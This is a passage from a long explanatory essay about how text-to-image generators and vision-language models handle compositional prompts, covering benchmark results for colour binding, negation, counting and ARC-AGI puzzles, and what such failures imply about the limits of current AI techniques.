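Ernest Davis's rerun of his 17 old prompts about unusual parts of objects, dated the same day as Alexander's post, comes closer to measuring a rate. He told GPT-4o what was wrong after each failed attempt. According to *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, four prompts still failed after three attempts, compared with 11 in November 2024 (he and Marcus had first reported 13). GPT-4o also failed one new prompt. It did well when the prompt simply assigned colours to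 parts. It drew a gold airplane with purple wings at the first attempt, and also a white bicycle with green wheels, which ChatGPT had failed to draw three times in November. The failures included an airplane with an eagle's wings in place of its own and a bicycle with no wheels.

### Alexander's harder prompt

Alexander's victory post also included the longer fox prompt, which GPT-4o didn't get quite right because it perched the raven almost an arm's length from the fox's neck. He attributed the error to something like a limited working memory. He compared this to multiplication, where language models, like people, can often multiply two-digit numbers without writing anything down but fail with three-digit ones.

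Some readers' experience supported him. One, who had made thousands of pictures as a hobby, thought a generator could handle only so much detail in one prompt. It might manage a character with blank golden eyes, but fail if the prompt also made her a dirty martial artist against a cyberpunk background, even though each detail was easy by itself. Another reader thought the raven was a layout problem, because it would have hidden the fox's head or been hidden by it.

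Neither explanation covers GPT-4o's failures on short prompts. It got Davis's bicycle with no wheels wrong even when he asked for nothing else. Several of Alexander's readers also found that it drew clocks with the hands at about ten past ten, as in most advertisements, whatever time they requested. When one of them repeatedly asked for 4:50, the program at one point changed the numbers on the dial and left the hands where they were. A single time of day takes little memory, and the mistake is more like the red stop sign, which also kept its usual look despite a prompt for something else.

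## What image generators still get wrong in 2026

GPT-4o's stuck clocks date from mid-2025, and OpenAI has replaced its image model several times since. The best generators now usually put colours on the right objects when a prompt names only two objects. But they still miscount objects, put them in the wrong place and draw things the prompt rules out. When a prompt has many requirements, they often get at least one wrong.

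OpenAI released its newest generator on 8 September 2026 and claimed in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that people were making more than 3 billion images a week with its models. Google's default is Nano Banana 2, also called Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, launched around the start of March. According to Tarre's *Google rolls out Nano Banana 2 as default AI image tool* (2026), Google still offers paying subscribers the slower Nano Banana Pro for specialised tasks. Other strong systems include Seedream 5.0 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, and open models such as FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, which anyone can download. Companies release models faster than researchers test them, so many of the results below come from slightly older models.

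### Whether the automatic graders can be trusted

Researchers can't pay people to check every picture, so most published scores come from programs. GenEval, a test from 2023, has 553 short prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. It uses an object detector to look for each object in the picture, then masks the background and uses CLIP to identify the object's colour. It calculates positions from the objects' outlines. When GenEval was new, its results matched people's judgements on 83% of pictures.

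Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected more than 23,000 human judgements to test whether this was still true. GenEval scored Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, at 44.8%, close to the human score of 42.5%. It scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the original Nano Banana, at 75.4%, but people accepted 93.1% of the pictures. GenEval's detector was trained on a fixed set of photographs, in which a dining table, for example, usually appears from above with chairs or people around it, so it became less reliable as generators began to produce pictures that looked different.

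By GenEval's automatic score, the first Nano Banana failed about a quarter of these simple prompts, but people rejected only about 7% of its pictures. After a language model had expanded the prompts, people accepted 96.7%. GenEval is therefore too easy to separate the best models, and *EPIC* (2026) also treats it as largely saturated. In that paper, GPT-5.5 re-examined pictures that GenEval had rejected and disagreed with some of the rejections for colours, counts and positions.

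*T2I-CompBench++* has similar weaknesses. According to *CoBind* (2026), it uses object detectors to check counts and 2D positions such as left and right, a depth estimate to help check "in front of" and "behind", and a multimodal model to judge actions and complex scenes. Any of these components can become outdated, as GenEval's detector did.

The choice of grader can also matter more than the choice of generator. On the leaderboard of T2I-CoReBench, a test with long prompts, Qwen-Image scores 79.6 for scenes with many attributes and 85.5 for written text. When *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reran Qwen-Image with its own grading set-up, it scored 91.0 for attributes and 65.0 for text. Comparing scores from different papers is therefore risky, even when the test has the same name.

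Kamath and colleagues designed GenEval 2 to be harder and to age more slowly. It has 800 prompts, each with between 3 and 10 requirements, such as an object, a colour, a count or a relation. "Two metal toys" has three requirements, and a prompt about seven purple flamingos, a green sheep and five metal croissants has ten. A question-answering model gives the probability pᵢ that the picture meets each requirement, and the score for the whole prompt is the geometric mean:

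(p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

This score ranks pictures much as people do, but it isn't a success rate. A picture that clearly meets nine requirements (p = 0.99 each) but clearly fails a tenth (p = 0.01) still scores 0.63, although a person would mark it wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 on this measure, while people judged only 31.0% of its pictures fully correct. GenEval's program underrated new models, but reading its successor's headline score as a success rate overstates how often they get a picture fully right.

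Graders also struggle with some of the same things as generators. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested 117 questions that needed close inspection, such as counting. A model that answered them directly agreed with people 68.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the model first drew a box around each object or a line along each pointer, and a short program did the counting or measuring. Graders have trouble with negation too. In *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), all eight question-answering models agreed less with people on whether a bench was non-wooden than on whether it was wooden.

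### Colours on one object and on two

The most precise test of colour binding is *Color Bind* (Shomer Chai, Peng and colleagues, 2025). It uses 35 named colours, such as cornflower blue, that two older versions of Stable Diffusion could draw reliably. It leaves out objects with a strong usual colour, such as bananas, so its results concern binding rather than prior override. A program finds each object and measures the distance between its colour and the requested one, on a scale designed to match human vision. A distance below 10 counts as correct.

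| Generator | One object | Two objects, similar colours | Two objects, distant colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 51% | 38% | 28% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 53% | 36% | 30% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 61% | 33% | 26% |
| FLUX-dev | 56% | 54% | 49% |

A suitcase in a slightly wrong shade of pink counts as a failure, so the comparison across each row is more informative than the percentages themselves. If a generator coloured each object independently, adding a second object would not affect the colour of the first. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, adding a second object cut accuracy by more than half when the two colours were very different. Similar colours reduced accuracy less, probably because an object that takes its neighbour's colour, or a blend of the two, may still be close enough to pass.

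Shomer Chai and colleagues then counted an object as correct if it matched either colour in the prompt. Stable Diffusion 2.1's accuracy on distant colours rose from 26% to 50%, recovering about two thirds of the accuracy it had lost when the prompt included a second object. Some of that gain is luck, since matching either of two colours is easier than matching one, but swaps and leakage clearly caused many of the errors.

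FLUX-dev lost only 7 points. It was no better than Stable Diffusion 2.1 at getting the exact shade of a single object, so its advantage was mainly in keeping two colours apart. Shomer Chai and colleagues also tested five methods that adjust the drawing process. One of them, SynGen, raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on distant colours from 28% to 56%, but all five made the colours of single objects less accurate on average. The study did not cover any models from OpenAI or Google, and none of the models it covered was among the best in 2026.

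### Cups that should not be red

Elfatairy and colleagues compared prompts such as "a red cup" with ones such as "a non-red cup". They used 4,800 prompts and eleven versions of open models, which drew 211,200 pictures. The object had to appear in the picture, so a generator could not pass by leaving it out. The generators got 85.0% of the pictures right when the prompt gave an object's colour and 31.3% right when it ruled a colour out.

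Poor results on prompts for a cup that is not red are worse than they look, because a generator that ignored the colour completely would often pass, since a cup can be many other colours. The word "red" seems to make red more likely to appear even when the prompt says to avoid it. This resembles Kirk and Krueger's guess that mentioning red flowers made a red stop sign more likely.

Better generators were not consistently better at following negated requirements. Averaged over colours, materials and relations, FLUX.2-dev met a single positive requirement 76.3% of the time and a single negated one 42.6% of the time. The much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 met 36.1% of the positive requirements and 44.1% of the negated ones. It probably passed more of the negated prompts because it was worse at drawing whatever the prompt mentioned. Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder with a version of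 CLIP trained on negation raised its overall score only from 14.5% to 14.9%.

The study did not include ChatGPT Images or Nano Banana. A system that rewrites prompts before generating an image could avoid the problem by changing "a non-red cup" to "a blue cup". These figures may therefore be much too low for the leading commercial systems.

### Counts, positions and unusual scenes

*Relations, negations, and numbers*, a 2024 study of DALL-E 3 by Colin Conwell, Rupert Tawiah-Quashie and Tomer Ullman, provides a historical baseline. In it, 178 people judged whether the model's pictures matched prompts about relations, negation and numbers. Agreement that the picture matched did not reliably reach 50% for any of the three kinds of prompt, and it was lowest for negation and numbers above three.

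By late 2025, the leading image generators that Kamath and colleagues tested did well on objects and fairly well on attributes, but worse on counting, positions and actions such as chasing. People who checked GenEval 2's requirements one at a time found that Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time. In many of the remaining attribute errors, the model gave a property to the wrong object, so the binding problem had become less common but had not disappeared.

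Two commercial models from 2025 show a similar pattern on T2I-CoReBench's leaderboard. The original Nano Banana scored 85.7 for scenes with many objects and 72.6 for scenes with many relations. GPT-Image-1, the model behind GPT-4o's pictures, scored 84.1 and 72.7.

Some short prompts also kept failing. In June 2025, Google's Imagen 4 failed four times out of four to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Marcus also asked it for a watch showing 3:20, and it failed both that prompt and a longer version in which a woman writes with her left hand and wears the watch on her right. When he asked for a bicycle with its parts labelled, the seat floated in the air. ChatGPT did better on some of his older examples but could not draw the woman with the watch. Marcus also asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, a new scene it was unlikely to have memorised, and it kept drawing a tree growing out of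 the monkey, even after acknowledging the mistake.

Ten months later, ChatGPT Images 2.0 drew the stack of horse, astronaut, pelican and bicycle described earlier. The picture Willison posted also has a road sign nobody requested, reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", and an astronaut with toes that can grip. One picture is weak evidence of how often a generator fails, and Marcus's four attempts with Imagen 4 are only slightly better.

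### The newest models on the hardest prompts

Hu and colleagues tested the newest commercial generators in the autumn of 2026, using 801 prompts chosen to be as hard as possible. One prompt describes a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and another describes 23 dice that add up to 131. A picture must first pass some easy checks, such as whether it contains dice at all, and gets full marks only if it also meets every hard requirement.

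| System | All prompts | Quantity and precision | Contrary to common sense | Space and 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2% | 2.7% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2% | 5.2% | 14.0% | 10.1% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 13.2% | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4% | 6.8% | 13.4% | 8.1% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9% | 17.1% | 27.8% | 11.2% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1% | 10.4% | 24.1% | 9.9% |
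| FLUX.2-dev | 3.5% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing a program | 40.5% | 40.8% | 38.4% | 26.7% |

Hu and colleagues point out that these figures are not failure rates for ordinary use. The figures are more useful for comparing models. Between March 2025 and September 2026, the overall score of OpenAI's image models nearly tripled, and their score on prompts that contradict common sense more than tripled. One such prompt describes a football team celebrating because it has the lowest score. This category is the closest to a request for a green stop sign.

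The grader gave no score when it couldn't locate the objects clearly enough, which happened more often with weaker models. Those models' scores may be somewhat too high because they probably exclude some of the worst pictures.

Much of the difficulty is in working out what to draw. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the generator's overall score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On prompts that required a calculation, such as the one with the dice, its score rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. But on spatial prompts it fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, so clearer descriptions did not help the generator arrange things in space.

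GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading language model, beat all the image generators by writing a web page whose code drew the scene. A program can place exactly 35 objects by repeating an instruction 35 times, whereas an image generator has no built-in counter. Astra's images looked worse than those from GPT-Image-2.5, scoring 4.61 out of 10 for appearance against 5.51.

### Whether errors add up or performance breaks down

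Errors in the separate parts of a prompt compound, as they did with Okawa and colleagues' coloured shapes. If a generator meets each requirement with probability 0.98, independently of the others, its chance of getting everything right is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 for 5 requirements

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55 for 30 requirements

Each extra requirement multiplies the chance of success by the same 0.98, so there is no threshold between 5 and 30 requirements. To get 90% of the 30-requirement prompts right, the generator would need to meet each requirement about 99.65% of the time, which means making about one sixth as many errors.

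If there were a sharp break instead, the generator might handle up to eight requirements almost perfectly and then fail nearly every time at nine. Or it might fail at one kind of requirement however short the prompt was.

GenEval 2 allows a rough check, because people judged both the separate requirements and the whole prompts. The benchmark has equal numbers of prompts with each number of requirements from 3 to 10. If a generator meets a share r of the requirements and its errors are independent, it should therefore get the following share of prompts completely right:

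(r³ + r⁴ + … + r¹⁰) / 8

| Generator, with expanded prompts | Requirements met | Whole prompts predicted | Whole prompts observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 76.8% | 21% | 22.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 80.4% | 27% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4% | 36% | 32.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 85.3% | 38% | 35.8% |

The predictions are within about four points of the results, so no further defect is needed to explain why a model that met 85.3% of requirements got only 35.8% of prompts right.

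The calculation fits the longest prompts less well. It predicts an average success rate of roughly 14% for these four models at ten requirements, but Kamath and colleagues found that success fell close to zero at the highest levels of complexity. This is probably partly because long prompts contain more of the difficult requirements. If Qwen-Image gets a position right 60% of the time, it can succeed on a prompt with two positions at most 36% of the time. Objects may also interfere with one another, as they did in Color Bind. Either effect would make the decline steeper without producing a sudden break.

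Elfatairy and colleagues' positive prompts gave similar results. HunyuanImage-2.1, another open model, met one requirement 66.2% of the time and two together 41.2%, close to the 43.8% expected if the model met each requirement independently. FLUX.2-dev fell from 76.3% to 50.1%, somewhat below the expected 58%, but a second relation also adds a third object to the scene.

If errors mainly add up as prompts get longer, almost any generator will fail on a long enough prompt. Marcus can then keep finding failures through the end of 2027, as he predicted, even while generators steadily improve. Developers could make long prompts work by improving how generators handle each part, as Alexander would expect. A sudden collapse in accuracy at a certain length would be better evidence that generators lack some ability to combine parts, but the GenEval 2 results show no clear sign of one.

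Errors adding up across many requirements can't explain failures on prompts with only one. Some generators failed far more often when asked for a cup that is not red, or a watch showing 3:20, than when asked to make an object a particular colour. These failures are better examples for Marcus's argument than a stage crowded with odd characters, although the published tests of the cup and watch prompts left out the newest commercial models.

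## Whether image failures bear on reasoning and general ability

A program that draws a stop sign in the wrong colour might still reason well about everything else. The error points to a limit on general intelligence only if it comes from an inability to combine meanings, systems that look at images and reason share that inability, general intelligence requires the missing ability, and known techniques can't supply it. Marcus accepts all four claims, and thinks general intelligence is impossible without compositionality, the ability to combine meanings. His opponents think the errors arise when the generator turns text into a picture, and so aren't evidence of poor reasoning.

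Marcus also places the fault in the connection, but on the language side. In *Horse Rides Astronaut, redux*, he got Google's Gemini to draw a horse riding an astronaut only after several failed attempts. He blamed Gemini's understanding of the request, as he had with Imagen. If he is right, the problem should also appear in tasks that involve no drawing.

### The binding problem in people and models

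Human vision has a very similar difficulty, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem. The brain uses shared resources to register the colours and shapes of all the objects in view, so it has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. People do this by attending to one object at a time. When they have to answer too quickly, they may report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle.

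Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested whether AI models have the same problem. They gave four chat models that accept pictures, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, a standard test called visual search. In the easy version, the models had to say whether a picture of red circles also contained a green one. All four were always right, however many circles there were. In the hard version, they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. The easy pictures were just as crowded, so crowding alone can't explain the drop.

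Campbell and colleagues found a similar limit in counting. The chat models were very accurate up to about five objects and much worse from six onwards. People who have no time to count also reach their limit between four and six. The models did best when the objects all differed in colour and shape, and worst when they were identical. Four image generators, including DALL-E 3 and Parti, also became much less reliable when asked to draw six or more of the same animal or food.

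The most direct evidence that chat models and image generators share a weakness comes from scenes with objects that are easy to mix up. A model given a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle can easily report or draw a yellow X, because the green triangle shares its colour with the X and its shape with the yellow triangle. Chat models made more mistakes in describing scenes that contained more of these triplets, and image generators made more mistakes when their prompts contained more of them.

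This shows that the same scenes are hard for both kinds of program, but not that the cause is the same. Some scenes may be harder for any person or program. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,250 people with three small models from Google on 18 kinds of visual search, and the searches with high error rates were mostly the same for both (a correlation of 0.82). But people and models went wrong in different ways. People took longer to make sure a target was absent. In some of the hard searches, the models answered "absent" almost regardless of the picture, and in others they favoured "present".

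The human comparison also weakens the last step of Marcus's argument. People are generally intelligent, yet they still make binding errors when they only glance at something. They can correct those errors by looking again, so it matters a great deal whether an AI system can do that too.

### Errors as a sign of reusable parts

Campbell and colleagues took binding errors as evidence that a model has learned reusable parts, which is almost the reverse of Marcus's conclusion. A network that has to represent 100 shapes in 10 colours could use a separate code for each of the 1,000 combinations, or it could combine 100 shape codes with 10 colour codes, for a total of 110. Only the reusable codes let it work out a green stop sign from green doors and red stop signs, as described earlier. But when several objects are present, the network can combine the wrong shape and colour codes, an error that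 separate codes would rule out.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, checked this inside Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, using 16 coloured letters. Letters that shared only a colour or only a shape had partly similar codes. The overall pattern had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern expected from reusable parts and 0.63 with the one expected from separate codes. This suggests that the models already have some of what Marcus says they lack, though it doesn't refute him, because he also wants a system to put the parts together correctly.

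Campbell and colleagues also tried to separate seeing from reasoning. They showed the models a pair of shapes and asked which of two other pairs had the same relations, such as the same shape but different colours. GPT-4v was right 91% of the time when all the pairs were in one picture and 99% when each pair had its own picture, so most of its errors came from seeing several objects at once. Gemini Ultra 1.5 improved only from 56% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%. It could list every object's features perfectly in both versions, so better vision would not have been enough to fix its errors.

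### Retests on newer models

*Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) improved the same kind of model without retraining it, by drawing three horizontal lines across each picture and telling the model to scan it strip by strip. On flat pictures, GPT-4o's average search score rose from 0.48 to 0.73 out of 1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 0.34 to 0.66. Written instructions without the lines were not enough. The models could evidently combine colour and shape better than their ordinary scores suggested, but they needed help to work through the picture in order.

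Newer models often don't need this help. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) had models look for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. The table gives the results for the most crowded pictures, which had 32 letters.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering at once | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning first | 98% |
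| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

Each figure comes from 50 pictures, so a model that scored 98% might have a true accuracy of only about 90%. But the improvement over GPT-4o, which did no better than guessing, is far too large to be luck.

GPT-5.5 seems to have improved partly by doing more work on harder pictures. When the target was present, it produced about five more reasoning tokens for each letter Wick added, but extra letters made almost no difference when the T was the only red letter. People's reaction times follow the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 did equally well with hardly any written reasoning, so a model can succeed without working through the letters in text.

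Wick's counting test is less informative than it looks. Claude Opus 4.8 was right 97% of the time and GPT-5.5 99%, but the answer was never more than four, and the older models Campbell and colleagues tested could already count that far. Wick also found that when Claude Opus 4.8 was shown only vertical bars and asked whether one was tilted, it was right just 51 times out of 100. Weak binding can't explain this failure, because the task requires only one feature.

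*Formalizing the Binding Problem*, also from June 2026, still describes AI models as markedly worse than the brain at binding, especially in cluttered scenes. But the studies it cites for this comparison date from 2023 to 2025, and Wick's results suggest that the comparison is partly out of date for the leading models.

Haputhanthri and colleagues showed that a small model can learn to bind without a new architecture. Campbell and colleagues had predicted that ordinary extra training would remove binding errors only if the model lost its reusable parts, and that models needed a way to process objects one at a time. To test this, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL to answer directly and another to write down each object's position, colour and shape before answering. Both learned to find a single target almost perfectly, but only the copy that listed objects still succeeded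 when a picture contained several targets, which should have been easier. Both copies also trained on pictures of up to ten objects. On larger numbers, the direct copy's accuracy fell to zero, while the other copy counted up to 15 objects well.

Haputhanthri and colleagues had to generate examples for each task, and both copies struggled to count things in photographs. Nevertheless, the method is evidence against treating binding errors as a permanent feature of neural networks. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* that ordinary vision-language models develop symbol-like markers for an object's position and use them to bind its features, and they traced binding errors to failures of these markers. This counts against the view that developers must build symbols in by hand, though the mechanism is not yet reliable enough to be what Marcus asked for.

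### ARC-AGI-2 and combining rules

In his July 2025 reply to Alexander, Marcus cited puzzles as well as image errors. He wrote that, as he understood it, AI still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-2, a collection of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, including on its puzzles about composition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

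Many of the puzzles in *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) are designed to combine several rules. In one, the solver must cut the grid down to a framed rectangle, resize the coloured shapes outside it and fit each shape into the hole with the same outline. Anyone who knows all three rules but puts a shape in the wrong hole gets no credit. Each puzzle in the test sets was solved by at least two members of the public. In May 2025 the best AI models scored 3%, which Chollet and colleagues regarded as too low to mean anything.

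Those scores were worse than an accumulation of small errors would predict. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the average puzzle took 1.3 steps in the earlier ARC-AGI-1 and 2.7 in ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3 had scored 53% on the earlier set, which would correspond to getting each step right about 61% of the time. If nothing else had changed, its score on the new puzzles should have been about

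0.61^2.7 ≈ 26%

and it was 3%. The new puzzles also had larger grids and more objects, so the extra steps were not the only difference. Still, Marcus had good reason to cite the result.

By the March 2026 survey, the best commercial systems had reached 54%. The survey still concluded that the drop between the two sets revealed fundamental limitations in compositional reasoning. Four months later, ARC Prize's *GPT-5.6 Series* listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5%. The low scores of 2025 therefore did not show a limit of AI systems in general, at least for puzzles of this length.

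The high score is good evidence that an AI system can combine rules in ways that are new to it, because every puzzle is different and ARC Prize does not publish the ones it uses to test commercial models. Marcus's objection to Alexander's bet still partly applies, since developers can train a model on many similar puzzles. That would make the model better at combining rules in this kind of puzzle, but would not necessarily help it elsewhere.

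Success with a few steps also doesn't guarantee success with many, because errors compound across steps as they do in long prompts. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time would solve about 92% of puzzles with 2.7 steps, but only about 74% of those with ten.

The score is also weak evidence about vision. An ARC grid is a table of symbols that people see as coloured squares, so a language model can read it as text. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026), three leading models had to report which cells of a grid were filled. They scored 34 to 54 points higher, out of 100, when text characters marked the cells than when plain squares did. When shown squares, one of the models, Gemini 3, sometimes reported crosses and L-shapes that looked nothing like the grid.

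The best evidence for the opposing view is that models from the same generation could reason about grids they read as text while badly misreporting grids they saw as pictures. If bad vision can exist alongside good reasoning, a wrong colour in a picture is weak evidence of bad reasoning. But good results on one kind of reasoning don't guarantee good results on other kinds. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover.

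### Tools, and what they may hide

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on those games was partly due to how ARC Prize had set it up to play them. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same model scored about three times as high once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long sessions. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that similarly preserved its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These figures leave it unclear what a model can do "by itself".

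The same question comes up when a language model draws by writing a program, as GPT-6 Astra did when it beat every image generator on Hu and colleagues' hard prompts. Such a program might contain the lines

sign.colour = "green"

flowers.colour = "red"

and the computer will then colour the sign green every time. It makes no difference how many red stop signs the model saw in training, provided that it writes the right lines.

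This success counts as evidence of how much present techniques can do, because running code is a very old method. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer but rejects aids built for a particular test. By that sensible standard, an ordinary programming language is a fair tool for drawing, but a ready-made routine for green stop signs is not.

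A model that draws by writing code still has to understand from the sentence that the sign is green and the flowers are red, and to write this down correctly. This moves the task of binding colours to objects from the image network into text, where language models seem to be much better at it. Marcus could fairly reply that a neural network that writes and runs programs is close to the hybrid he wanted. Its success would then be evidence against a limit on present techniques, but not against his claim that scaling neural networks alone will fail.

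The more general reply is that a tool can hide a weakness that remains inside the model. Izadi and colleagues write that tools of this kind improve performance but "do not enrich the models' intrinsic reasoning capabilities". For example, in *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked GPT-6.1 to list and count the shapes in a crowded picture. It correctly listed all 173, then gave totals that added up to 188. Across 50 such pictures, it produced 20 perfect lists, 19 of them with wrong totals. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced 39 perfect lists, all with wrong totals.

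When the models made the list first and a short program did the counting, GPT-6.1's errors fell by 85% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 99%. Someone who saw only the repaired answers would think both models could count. The weakness would still matter without the program, or when the model had to use the total in its own reasoning. But the example also supports the opposing view, because the models had seen every shape correctly and failed only in reporting the number. The repair made little difference on photographs with one kind of object.

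A hidden weakness that never affects the picture is harmless to the person who asked for it, but it matters more for general ability, because a general system has to handle tasks that nobody has built a tool for. Researchers could test for such a weakness by taking the tool away or by looking at tasks that are hard to put into code. Hu and colleagues' results already hint at one, since GPT-6 Astra's programs did worst on scenes that depended on space and depth.

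A system that inspects and corrects its drawing may also overlook its own mistakes, as GPT-4o did with Marcus's stage prompt. Shi and colleagues measured a similar problem in a task where models had to click on the right part of a screen. A second run of GPT-6.1 caught 17% of the model's misses, while a different, cheaper model caught 61% but raised more false alarms. If the same rates applied to drawings and 20 in 100 were wrong, checking with the same model would leave about 17 errors unnoticed, compared with about eight for the other model.

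## How far a failure should move a forecast

Nobody can test every AI system that known methods could produce, so any claim about the best of them goes beyond the evidence. A claim based on a failure goes much further beyond it than a claim based on a success. That is why the commenter could see eight red stop signs without changing their estimate of "a maximally capable AI".

### What one test shows about the best possible system

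Let q(s) be the share of prompts of some kind that system s gets right, and let S be the set of all systems that people could build with present methods and hardware. For that kind of prompt, the ceiling of present techniques is

C = max q(s), taken over every s in S

The highest score any system could reach is at least the score of whichever system is tested. If that system gets 90% right, the ceiling is at least 90%, however badly other systems do. If it gets 20% right, the ceiling could still be anywhere from 20% to 100%, because the failures show a limit of that system only.

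However, the best score out of many is often partly luck. Suppose 100 generators all have a true success rate of 50%, and a researcher gives each of them ten prompts. The chance that at least one gets nine or ten right is about 66%. Researchers should test the top scorer again on fresh prompts before treating its score as the new minimum.

One way to show that a limit exists is a mathematical proof whose assumptions hold for real systems. The bag-of-words encoder described earlier gives a prompt and its colour-swapped twin identical numbers, so a generator that receives only those numbers has to treat both prompts alike. No picture fits both, so its average success rate across the two prompts is at most 50%, however large the generator is. The proof is sound, but it applies only to encoders that lose word order, and Imagen's encoder evidently didn't.

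A sound proof can also have no bearing on what a system does. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) discusses Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that a program trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. Bowman, who studies language processing at New York University, finds this convincing if "meaning" is a relation between language and something outside it. But by that definition, a translation program that learned a rich model of the world from text alone would still not have learned meaning, however well it translated. Bowman found other researchers citing the argument as if it were about how well particular models perform on tests. Two of them used it to justify a new training technique, even though their model still learned from text alone.

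The other way to show a limit is to find the same failure in systems that differ in the relevant ways, though this is easy to get wrong.

### A failure that looked deep

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when someone tests it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on something. They know that unsupported things fall but lack the motor control to show it.

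Firestone recommended removing such obstacles before concluding that a machine lacks an ability. For example, many image-recognition networks label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, apparently because they ignore shape. When researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture didn't help, the networks used shape, which they had been able to do all along but had never needed to do in their earlier training. Clark and Jaini similarly tested colour binding by having Imagen choose between captions instead of drawing, and it matched shapes to colours essentially every time.

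As an example of a failure that survived this treatment, Firestone chose the task of judging whether two shapes are the same or different. An earlier team had trained nine convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images, and all nine did little or no better than guessing. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. Blurry eyesight, a restricted choice of answers or pictures tailored to people couldn't explain this. The team wrote of a "fundamental inability", and Firestone agreed that the difference was probably deep, at least for networks of this kind, though he added that some other test might prove him wrong.

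Three years later, *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) showed that the failure depended heavily on earlier training. Networks with no earlier training still did no better than guessing. But a network already trained with CLIP's contrastive method, then trained further on pairs of squiggles, averaged 97.8% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, none of which were in the further training. So the method that the commenter blamed for the red stop signs helped greatly with a different visual relation. The choice of examples for the further training also mattered. When the same CLIP-trained network was given photographs instead of squiggles, it scored 50% on squiggles, no better than guessing.

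The most successful of these networks was a transformer, so a sceptic could still have blamed the convolutional design. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, removed that explanation. They took convolutional designs from the original study and changed only the training procedure, keeping the data the same. If Lₜ is the error on shapes of type t, ordinary training looks for numbers φ that minimise

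Σₜ Lₜ(φ)

while their method, meta-learning, looks for a starting point θ that minimises

Σₜ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ))

The expression in brackets is the network after one small training step on shapes of that type. This rewards a network for being easy to train, and so for learning what the types have in common.

The networks averaged about 50% accuracy on ten types of shape with ordinary training, but the deepest one was almost perfect with meta-learning. Gupta and colleagues then left one type out of training at a time and tested the network on the missing type. Accuracy was around 95% or higher for seven of the ten types and lower for the other three.

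The nine networks differed in depth and filter size, but a large part of the cause of their failure was in the training, so they were a less varied sample than they seemed. Similarly, the fact that DALL-E 2 and Imagen came from different companies doesn't make them a varied sample, because the company that trains a generator is not a plausible cause of misplaced colours. To support a claim about all known techniques, the same failure would have to appear in systems with different encoders, captions, training objectives and methods of generating images.

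### Working the update

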